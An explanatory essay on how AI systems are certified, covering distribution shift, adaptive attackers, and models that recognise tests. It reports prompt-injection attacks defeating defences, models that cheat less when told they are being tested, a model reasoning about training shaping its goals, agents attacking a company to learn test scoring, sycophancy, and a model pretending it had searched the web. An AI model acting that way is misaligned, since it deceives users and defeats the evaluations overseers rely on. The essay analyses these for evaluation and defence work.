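Sometimes the correct answer changes. A model that gives good tax advice in March may give bad advice in April, after the government changes a threshold, even if people ask the same questions. The conditions around the model can also change, for instance when a developer connects it to a new tool. The most difficult case is a kind of input that nobody tested, because then there is no failure rate to adjust.

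Bensalem and colleagues define a model's failure rate by adding up the probabilities, under the operational profile, of all the inputs it gets wrong. When some inputs are of an untested kind, the overall rate is

(1 − s) × p + s × q

where s is the share of untested kinds in real use, p is the failure rate on the tested kinds and q is the rate on the untested ones. The tests put a limit on p, but q could be anything up to 100%.

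If s is 5% and p is 0.1%, the guaranteed limit is 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%, which is 51 times the tested rate. More tests of the same kinds would barely help, since even a perfect record on them would leave the limit at 5%. To guarantee an overall rate of 0.2%, the evaluators would have to show that untested kinds make up no more than about 0.1% of real inputs.

The 5.1% is a worst case, and most models do better than that on unfamiliar inputs. If the evaluators had good reason to believe that q was at most 2%, the overall limit would drop to about 0.2%. But that reason would have to come from other tests or from a theory, as Annex D requires.

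### Equal scores, different models

Several rules can fit the same test, so a model with an excellent score may have learned one that fails elsewhere. For example, the two-node network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) returns every number unchanged. The single node max(0, x) gives the same answers for positive numbers but turns −3 into 0. An evaluator who tests only positive numbers can't tell the two apart, no matter how many tests they run.

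D'Amour and colleagues (2022) named this problem underspecification. They trained models repeatedly by the same method, changing only details such as the random starting weights. The models scored almost equally on the ordinary test set, but their performance differed in new conditions, such as on medical images from an unfamiliar type of camera. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) likewise write in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that slight changes to the training settings can produce very different models, most of which perform about equally well.

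A certificate for one set of weights doesn't carry over to a retrained model, even one with the same training data and the same test score. Evaluators can choose between the two models only by testing them in the conditions of use that the original test didn't cover, and they have to think of those conditions first.

### Medical advice with and without the public

A change of user can matter as much as a change of subject. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in February 2026, reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants received descriptions of patients with symptoms such as a sudden severe headache, then had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action. Three groups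 each used a different language model, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each approach was right.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

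The people with a model were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming at least one were 1.76 times theirs.

Some of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. They mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The user's first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely. More was lost afterwards because people often didn't pick the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and only a third of these were correct.

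Standard tests did not predict any of these results. Some models scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions in cases where fewer than 20% of the people using them succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their scores on a scenario were unrelated to how well real people did on it.

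The participants were not ill. The researchers collected the data in 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old models. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, so the percentages are probably out of date. But the problem with the test method remains, because an exam score for a newer model still leaves out the person who has to describe the symptoms.

### An update that passed its checks

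OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's pre-release checks.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of real users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

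Distribution shift explains part of this. OpenAI had noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, but its checks had not focused on that use. The trial with real users did draw on actual use, but its measurements were flawed, because a user who enjoys being agreed with may give a thumbs-up to exactly the answer that should count as a failure. OpenAI had also begun using such ratings in training, which it thinks contributed to the problem.

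The company had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but it believes that together they caused the sycophancy. Certifiers who approve a series of small updates by testing each one on its own could miss the same kind of effect.

### Forecasting the next release

OpenAI has since tried to make its tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive models. The researchers cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the newer model's release, the researchers could compare their forecasts of how often it would misbehave with the rates in real conversations.

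The forecasts were useful but uneven. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), an earlier summary of the work, reports that they were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

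The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts for this model were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same. However, they came closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the cases where accuracy matters most.

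To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own deployment a second time. The model and the messages were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the test setup. The setup caused most of the large errors. With a perfect setup, using messages from the previous model's deployment would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5.

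This suggests that what people ask ChatGPT changes fairly little between one release and the next, and that evaluators should worry at least as much about reproducing the conditions of use. That is hard when a model uses tools, because websites and files change. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, the researchers had a second model imitate the tools' responses and a third model distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. At first, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitator had access to the original session, the code and records of past responses, this rose to 49.5%, which meant the third model did no better than guessing.

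The study covers a favourable case, an established product with a huge number of users. A company with a new kind of product has no earlier conversations to replay. The study leaves out business customers and conversations with attached files. The method can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and the researchers warn against relying on it when a new model can do something substantially new.

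### Does crossing a shift require understanding?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers the harder case in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He is partly answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who argued in 2021 that AI would become safe if developers adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions. A year later Achiam urged people to "sit down and actually write a damn specification." He imagined hundreds of pages setting out the required behaviour and acceptable error for each application.

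Byrnes worked at an engineering research firm where colleagues built an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test the instrument there, but they could test it under heat, radiation and vibration, and compare the measurements with a detailed model of how it worked. The instrument worked the first time. Byrnes thinks engineers handle distribution shift this way, by understanding a product well enough to predict its behaviour in places where they can't test it.

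Byrnes thinks nobody can do this yet for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for example, found and run a company by itself for years. Nobody could specify what such a system should do each day, because it would be valuable for doing things nobody had thought of. A list of prohibitions doesn't solve the problem either. If the system follows only the letter of the list, it will find loopholes, and if developers could make it follow the spirit, the single line "don't do bad things" would be enough. Byrnes still wants the engineering practices, because such a system might have to work the first time, but he admits he doesn't know how to apply them.

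A commenter on the post proposed starting with narrow tasks and making models extremely reliable at them, perhaps with a 99.99% success rate. The commenter thought this could be a large part of the solution to problems with AI, though not all of it, just as vehicle engineering doesn't solve every problem with traffic. Byrnes replied that this is like engineering a car for a dry, warm indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour. The car might be 99.99% reliable there and fail in cold rain at high speed. He expects companies to use AI outside the conditions it was engineered for, because there is so much money in it.

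A certificate for the indoor track is valid, and useful to somebody who owns such a track, so the commenter seems to be right about the claim. But Byrnes seems to be right about the danger, because the certificate becomes misleading when nothing keeps the car inside. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on whether anyone can enforce the certificate's limits, which looks much easier for a program that reads X-rays than for an AI that runs a company.

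The GPT-4o episode offers some support to both Achiam and Byrnes. OpenAI had a written specification that discouraged sycophancy, which made it easy to recognise the update as a failure afterwards. But the specification didn't prevent the failure, because nobody had turned that part of it into a test.

Byrnes also rejects the idea that gradual progress will make the shifts small enough to handle by trial and error. He compares this to testing whether a nuclear weapon will ignite the atmosphere by first trying a smaller one. Suspension bridges have a slightly more encouraging history. They became slender gradually, and several, including the Golden Gate Bridge, moved noticeably in the wind before Tacoma Narrows fell. Gradual change did give designers warnings, but they needed to realise what the warnings meant.

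### Stating where a certificate applies

The most direct remedy is to limit the certificate to a stated operating domain. For a driverless car this might be certain streets, speeds and weather. Nessler and colleagues want the domain described precisely enough that somebody could use the description to collect random test cases. For a medical system, the description would include the type of X-ray machine, how staff position the patient, and which groups of patients are covered. Independent experts who read it should agree on what belongs in the domain.

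One example is a hypothetical kitchen knife that learned to cut by practising on vegetables. The claim that it "cuts vegetables" is too vague to test, but a tester could measure how often it fails while somebody prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. The failure rate might be different in a restaurant, or in China.

A domain also needs something to enforce it, as a relief valve enforces a boiler's pressure limit. A car can block its automatic mode outside the approved streets, and an X-ray program can reject images from the wrong machine. A chatbot that accepts any text has no such simple check, and a notice telling people not to ask for medical advice will not stop them. The medical trial also suggests that the domain should include the users. A certificate for use by doctors who enter a full case history would not cover use by patients who describe their own symptoms.

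### Sampling from real use

Within the domain, evaluators should draw their tests from the real operational profile. Nessler and colleagues insist on drawing them at random, after training. They reject fixed test sets for certification, even carefully built ones. Once a fixed set decides who may sell a product, information about it will leak into training, and the score will no longer show how the model performs on new inputs.

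This requires data on real use, which usually means getting the developer's private records and the users' permission. Outsiders can do something similar with public data, but less accurately. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. A new product has no records of use, so its makers need a supervised trial with the people who will use it, as Bean and colleagues recommend.

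The sample also goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during a single model's time in service than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain some of that variation. A certificate based on last year's conversations therefore needs an expiry date or regular new samples. The GPT-4o update also showed that even a perfect sample is of little use if the graders measure the wrong thing.

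### Catching unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also add a detector that flags inputs unlike those in the tests, so that a person handles them or the system declines them. In the earlier example, 5% of inputs were of an untested kind. If a detector catches 90% of these, 0.5% of all inputs are untested and undetected. The limit on the overall failure rate then drops from 5.1% to about 0.6%, provided that the system handles the flagged inputs safely.

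The detector will also flag some ordinary inputs. If it flags 2% of them, it will flag about 6.4% of all inputs. For a service with 100 million requests a day, that is 6.4 million, far too many for people to review. The system therefore has to respond safely without human review, which is easier in some products than in others. A car can often pull over, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a chatbot may do harm by declining to discuss chest pain.

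The 90% is also hard to justify. Evaluators can measure it only on unfamiliar inputs they have thought of, and the detector may do worse on the rest. This is the original problem again, though perhaps in an easier form, since a detector only has to flag an input as unfamiliar, not answer it correctly.

A detector can't pick up some shifts. When a government changes a tax threshold, the questions look the same as before but the correct answers change, so somebody has to keep checking the model's answers. In the medical trial, a message that mentioned a headache but not how suddenly it began looked ordinary. A doctor would have asked about that, and a model would have to do the same.

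## What if the system, its maker or an attacker adapts to the test?

In an adaptive failure, the test or the safeguard is part of the cause. For example, a manufacturer prepares a special sample for the laboratory, a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, or an attacker studies a filter and finds a way around it. A distribution shift comes from changes that would have happened without the test, such as a government changing a tax threshold after a chatbot's tax advice has been tested. Evaluators can correct a distribution shift by making the test more like real use, but a manufacturer, model or attacker that adapted to the first test may adapt to the new one as well.

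If the system, its maker or an attacker adapts to the test, the system has one failure probability under test, p_test, and another in use, p_use. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that p_test is below 1 in 10,000. Those tests put a limit on p_use only if something connects the two probabilities. For a boiler the connection is physical, since steel responds to pressure in the same way whoever applies it.

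Suppose a system behaves perfectly in every test it recognises, and fails at its usual rate in tests it mistakes for real use. If it recognises a share r of the tests, p_test is (1 − r) × p_use. After n clean tests, the 95% limit is

p_use < 3 / (n × (1 − r))

With 30,000 tests, the limit is 1 in 1,000 if the system recognises 90% of them, and 1 in 100 if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, there is no limit, however many tests the evaluators add. Evaluators seldom know what share of the tests the system recognises, so they don't know which limit applies.

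### Makers who prepare for the test

Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, caught fire on 14 June 2017, and 72 people died. The public inquiry found in its final report of September 2024 that the companies that made the cladding and insulation had manipulated fire tests and misled the market about the results.

Celotex made most of the insulation. In May 2014 the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a British testing organisation, fire-tested a full-size wall that contained the product. Fire-resistant boards in critical positions helped the wall pass, and the BRE's test report did not mention them. The inquiry concluded that the BRE was complicit.

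Arconic made the cladding panels used on Grenfell Tower. Builders could rivet them flat to the wall or hang them in a folded form called a cassette, which performed much worse in fire tests. According to the inquiry, Arconic concealed this danger from 2005 until after the fire. Kingspan, which made insulation, kept relying on a 2005 test after changing the product that had been tested.

More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the tested walls differed from the ones people were buying. The inquiry recommended that manufacturers give the regulator a product's full testing history, so that they can't show only the favourable results. Even an honest maker can benefit from picking the best result. If a product has an even chance of passing a test, a maker who tests it five times in private has a 97% chance of at least one pass. An AI developer who trains many versions of a model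 and releases the one with the best score benefits in a similar way, because part of that score is luck.

In Volkswagen's case, the product itself behaved differently in the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in some diesel cars detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxide that the standard allowed. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure, according to the EPA violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These inputs closely matched the official test procedure. The EPA had standardised that procedure to compare cars fairly, but this also made it easy to recognise.

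### A crowd that responds to the bridge

A load can adapt without anyone intending to deceive. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, opened on 10 June 2000. *Damper Retrofit of the London Millennium Footbridge* (2019) reports that nearly 100,000 people used it that day, and that the authorities closed it on 12 June because the deck swayed sideways with accelerations of up to a quarter of gravitational acceleration.

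Walkers fell into step with the sway, as on the Passerelle Solferino in Paris, but this seems to explain only part of the motion. The most careful study estimated that just 20% of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. People who are out of step can still add to the motion, because they shift their weight to keep their balance, and on average this pushes the deck in the direction it is already moving.

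The number of walkers matters because each one cancels a little of the bridge's damping, the loss of energy that makes a vibration die away. If the bridge has total damping D and each walker cancels d, the sway dies away with fewer than D/d people on the deck and grows with more. If D/d is 150, a crowd of 140 may notice little, but a crowd of 160 can set off a growing sway, so a successful test with 140 people would be poor evidence about 160.

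Engineers chose to damp the bridge's sway because stiffening the bridge would have spoiled its slender design. *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* describes how they worked out the damping needed to stop the sway from building up, then added 37 viscous dampers and more than 50 tuned mass absorbers, which are weights on springs that move against the sway. They tested the bridge with groups of up to 2,000 people. According to Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, the problem was unrelated to the bridge's particular form, and many other bridges would move in the same way under a similar crowd.

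The crowd tests worked because walkers respond to a moving deck in much the same way every time, and none of them was trying to defeat the dampers. Once the engineers had measured the walkers' response, they could design for it.

### Attackers who study the defence

Much of the recent evidence on attackers concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. If the agent follows them, it may leak data or take an action its user never requested. Developers often test a defence against a fixed collection of these attacks, but an adaptive attacker tries an attack, sees what happens and changes it.

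*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on browser agents. Against the SnapGuard defence, fixed attacks succeeded 15.9% of the time and adaptive attacks 80.6%. Averaged over all the defences, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time. Attack success rose most against defences that had looked good in the fixed test, so the fixed scores were a poor guide to which defence to buy.

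Earlier results are similar. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks broke through each of eight published defences more than half the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against most of 12 defences. The paper still recommends detectors as one part of a defence, since they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

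In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a detector blocked 94.5% of the original malicious pages. But when attackers had up to 64 adaptive attempts on each of 1,024 tasks, they succeeded in 84.2% of tasks with the detector, compared with 93.6% without it. Repeated attempts account for some of the difference between the detector's results on the original pages and against adaptive attackers. Even an attacker who learned nothing between attempts would get at least one page past such a detector about 97% of the time with 64 attempts, if the attempts were independent. Users might not notice a successful attack, because in 182 of the 194 that changed something, the agent also finished the user's task.

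Some defences have held up against attacks that adapt. *PromptArmor* (2025) tested its own defence with an automated attack that used feedback to improve, and the attack's success rate stayed low. This is better evidence than a fixed test, but it covers only one attack method, chosen by the people who built the defence. *Beyond Pattern Matching* suggests that the defences which last tend to depend on something the attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. This seems right, and it would give a certifier something to check besides a success rate.

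### An approval that lasted a few weeks

Cryptographers have long expected attackers to improve. They publish a new design, invite experts to break it, and trust it more the longer it survives. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and its designers meant it to resist quantum computers. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, the US standards agency NIST named HAWK as one of nine candidates to reach the third round (*Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026).

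Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, reports that HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years before the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a 67-million-fold reduction. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

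Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June, weeks after NIST's announcement. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and larger keys remained impractical to attack. But restoring the intended security would have meant doubling the key size, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal.

HAWK even had a kind of design theory. Its designers had proved that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve a certain mathematical puzzle. *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that the proof is still correct. But the designers had chosen the key sizes by estimating how much computation the best attack on the puzzle would take, and their estimate was too high.

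The review did give some warning. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK designer Leo Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week, so HAWK might not have lasted much longer without the AI.

Reviewers could say only that the best attack known in May 2026 would cost a certain amount. A safe's attack-time rating likewise depends on the tools burglars have at the time of testing. A certificate for resistance to attack therefore needs a date, the attacker's assumed skill and budget, and a rule for withdrawing it when somebody finds a cheaper attack. Reviews of AI safeguards should probably be frequent, because attackers can use each new model to help them.

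### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about them, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would cause anyone real harm.

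Li and colleagues scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. The study measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. A model might recognise a test without being asked and still behave normally.

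The evidence on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study that compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they thought they were being observed and when they thought they were not. The rates differed by more than one percentage point for only five models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another study, in which researchers inserted or removed a model's written remarks about being tested, with little effect on its answers. But written remarks are an incomplete record of what a model has recognised.

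*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026 that found a much larger effect in a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task that tempted it to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

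An evaluator who ran only the labelled test would have seen Fable 5.2 cheat about a fifth as often as it does without the label. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But on a separate task not designed as a trap, the model still exploited weaknesses in the grading.

Anthropic looked for the same effect inside its models. It reported that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An automated judge produced these figures from readings of the model's internal activity. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no indication of how the choices changed, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because a certifier needs to know how far p_use differs from p_test,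 and the 43% figure measures neither.

A model that recognises a test may behave worse, rather than better, because it infers that its actions have no consequences. OpenAI has also seen models correctly identify a safety test but misjudge what it rewards. They can then follow a dangerous instruction because they predict that obedience will score well.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to draw a conclusion about a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested.

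Models may also adapt to training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report on transcripts reviewed at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Without any prompting, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its current actions might become training material and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. It appeared to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training so that training would not change those goals. Højmark and Newman therefore want evaluators to study models during training as well as at the end.

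In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company mainly to learn how a test would score them. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

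### Making tests harder to recognise

After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add evaluations to look for software that recognises a test. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reports that the agency would no longer rely exclusively on laboratory tests. A manufacturer can't easily program a car to recognise a test if the test is an ordinary drive.

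Keeping the test secret also helps for a while. But each result gives the maker some information about the test, and a maker who can submit 20 versions of a model may learn what the test rewards. Evaluators can limit the number of attempts and publish all results, including failures. These measures don't help if the model can recognise any test, even one that neither it nor its maker has seen.

The figures from Li and colleagues give a rough idea of what more realistic tests could achieve. Suppose a model's ratings of tests and of real use follow two bell curves of equal width, and it sets its threshold so that it mistakes no more than 5% of real records for tests. With a score of 0.89, it would recognise about 54% of the tests. If it behaved perfectly in those, 30,000 clean tests would still limit p_use to about 1 in 4,600, instead of 1 in 10,000.

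This is less discouraging than one might expect, but it is an average over many kinds of test. A scenario in which an agent happens to find its manager's embarrassing emails is probably much easier to spot as a test than a routine coding task. Dangerous failures may occur only in the scenarios that are easiest to recognise. Evaluators therefore need to measure recognition separately for each test that supports an important claim.

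Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT, makes tests more realistic, but the conversations carry traces of the model that took part in them. Li and colleagues replaced as many as the last nine messages in real conversations with newly generated ones, and the ratings still depended on which company's model had written the original. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family of models as the one being tested. OpenAI could do this because it was replaying conversations with its own earlier models.

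Evaluators can avoid having to make tests realistic by sampling live use. Those conversations are with real customers, so there is no test for the model to recognise, and evaluators can choose afterwards which ones to examine. Live samples also show which attacks people are trying. The drawback is that evaluators find failures only after they have affected someone.

Random samples are also inefficient at finding rare opportunities for harm. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day and one in 10 million gives the model a chance to do something seriously harmful, so the model gets ten chances a day. Evaluators who check 100,000 random requests a day would see one of these every 100 days on average, and by then the model would have had about 1,000. Searching for such requests with an automated filter would work better, but evaluators would then have to measure how many the filter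 misses.

### Looking inside the model

If researchers can find the internal activity that corresponds to recognising a test, they can suppress it and see whether the system's behaviour changes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the recognition suppressed, the model was in some cases more likely to misbehave when given a tempting opportunity, so the ordinary test had made it look somewhat safer than it was.

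Suppressing a model's awareness of the test is a more direct check than adding realistic details and hoping that the model doesn't notice. But the evaluators are then testing an altered model. If it behaves worse, they may have removed its awareness of the test or damaged something else. They may also see no change because they suppressed only part of the awareness. Outside evaluators need access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models do not always grant.

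Researchers can check such a method on a model whose behaviour in tests they already know. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in computer code, during tests but not in ordinary use. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activity towards the pattern for ordinary use, it added fewer hints. They could tell that the method worked because they had created the behaviour themselves.

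### Planting faults to test the auditors

Auditors can be tested in the same way. One team trains a model with a hidden fault, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, four teams audited a model with a hidden objective. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

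Aircraft engineers have long used trials like this for crack inspection. A laboratory prepares metal specimens with cracks of known sizes, mixes them with uncracked ones and gives them to inspectors who don't know which is which. The engineers then plot the probability of detection against crack size. A common requirement is to establish, with 95% confidence, a size at which inspectors find at least 90% of cracks. For cracks of a single size, this takes 29 detections out of 29, because inspectors who find only 90% of cracks would find all 29 less than 5% of the time. If they miss one, they need 45 out of 46.

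The same arithmetic applies to planted faults in AI models, and it shows that testing four teams on one fault establishes little. How much a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden fault depends on the auditors' detection rate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. If auditors who detect 90% of such faults find none, the chance drops to about 2.4%. If they detect only half, it drops to 11%. An auditor who has never tried to find a planted fault doesn't know which figure applies.

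One advantage crack inspectors have over AI auditors is that cracks have a size. An engineer can assume that an inspection missed a crack just below the size inspectors reliably find, calculate how many flights it would take to become dangerous, and schedule the next inspections before then. If the crack would need 10,000 flights and inspectors check every 5,000, they get two chances to find it. With a 90% chance of detection at each inspection, they would miss it twice in only 1% of cases, provided the misses are independent. Hidden faults in a model have no agreed size or rate of growth, and a second audit with the same methods would probably miss the same fault.

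The other advantage of testing metal is that laboratories can grow realistic cracks by loading it repeatedly. Nobody knows how closely a fault planted in a model resembles one that arises by itself in training. A fault that researchers train into a model over a few days may be easier to find than one that developed over months. A real fault might also make the model tend to behave well during audits, and cracks have no equivalent. Researchers can plant that tendency too, but only in the forms they have thought of.

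Trials can also overstate how well inspectors perform, because inspectors who know they are being tested may look harder than usual. Airports deal with this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans during ordinary shifts and measuring how many the screeners catch. An AI auditor's client could similarly slip models with planted faults into the normal queue without telling the auditor which ones.

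## What do today's AI approval schemes test?

Several schemes for approving AI systems are in use or nearly ready. The EU's AI Act covers uses that lawmakers consider high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States have published guidance on machine learning in aircraft. UL 4600 is an American standard for driverless vehicles. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to an AI medical device along with the device. The Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA certifies machine-learning systems under a scheme it developed with university researchers.

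| Scheme | Claim | Tests | Numerical threshold | Who judges | What triggers a retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | System meets the act's requirements for its purpose | Maker chooses them in advance | Maker chooses it | Usually the maker, sometimes an outside body | A substantial modification |
| Aviation guidance | Function is safe enough in a given aircraft | Separate test data, plus checks on data and training | Depends on how serious a failure would be | Aviation authority | A retrained model |
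| UL 4600 | Vehicle is acceptably safe where it will operate | Whatever the safety argument needs | None | Independent assessor | A change that affects the argument |
| FDA change plans | Device stays safe and effective after listed changes | Tests described in the plan | Plan states one for each change | FDA judges the plan, maker runs the tests | A change outside the plan |
| TÜV AUSTRIA | System performs well enough in a defined domain | Random samples from that domain | Comes from a risk analysis | TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors | Any change to the model |

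Levy and Perl point out that no major regulatory framework for AI sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so their own certificate starts with an authority setting one. Leaving the limit open is partly sensible, because an error rate that is fine for sorting holiday photographs would be far too high for reading X-rays. But if the maker chooses the limit, somebody else needs to check that it is strict enough.

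### One finished standard in Europe

Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. The maker tests the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen beforehand to suit the system's purpose, documents the work, and states the system's accuracy in the instructions. For most of the act's listed uses, including hiring and education, nobody outside the company has to check the assessment before the sale. Some biometric systems must go to an outside assessor, called a notified body.

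If the AI is a safety component of a product with its own EU rules, such as a lift, the assessment follows those rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, explains that such a product does not automatically need a notified body, and that the maker can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product's own rules allow it. The maker's stated purpose also determines whether an AI component has a safety function. A component intended only for convenience or efficiency has none, so makers may have some room to avoid the stricter rules by describing their products carefully.

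Harmonised standards are technical standards that the European Commission requests from two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The law presumes that a system built to these standards meets the corresponding requirements, so they will largely determine what makers test. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the two bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline in August 2025. The delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

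The standards bodies have so far finished one standard, EN 18286, which took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. A company with excellent procedures can still produce a model that fails too often. The standards on accuracy, robustness and data quality are still in development, so in construction terms, the EU has agreed on something like factory production control but not yet on the prototype test.

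Nessler and colleagues complained in 2023 that the draft act demanded a huge number of documents but set no testable level of quality. The draft also never mentioned that test data should be a random sample. One of the critics works for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells this kind of test, but the complaint seems partly right. The final act requires test data to be sufficiently representative, but *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody has defined exactly what this means for the large datasets used in machine learning.

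Outsiders also have trouble following how the standards are developed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to make their development more transparent.

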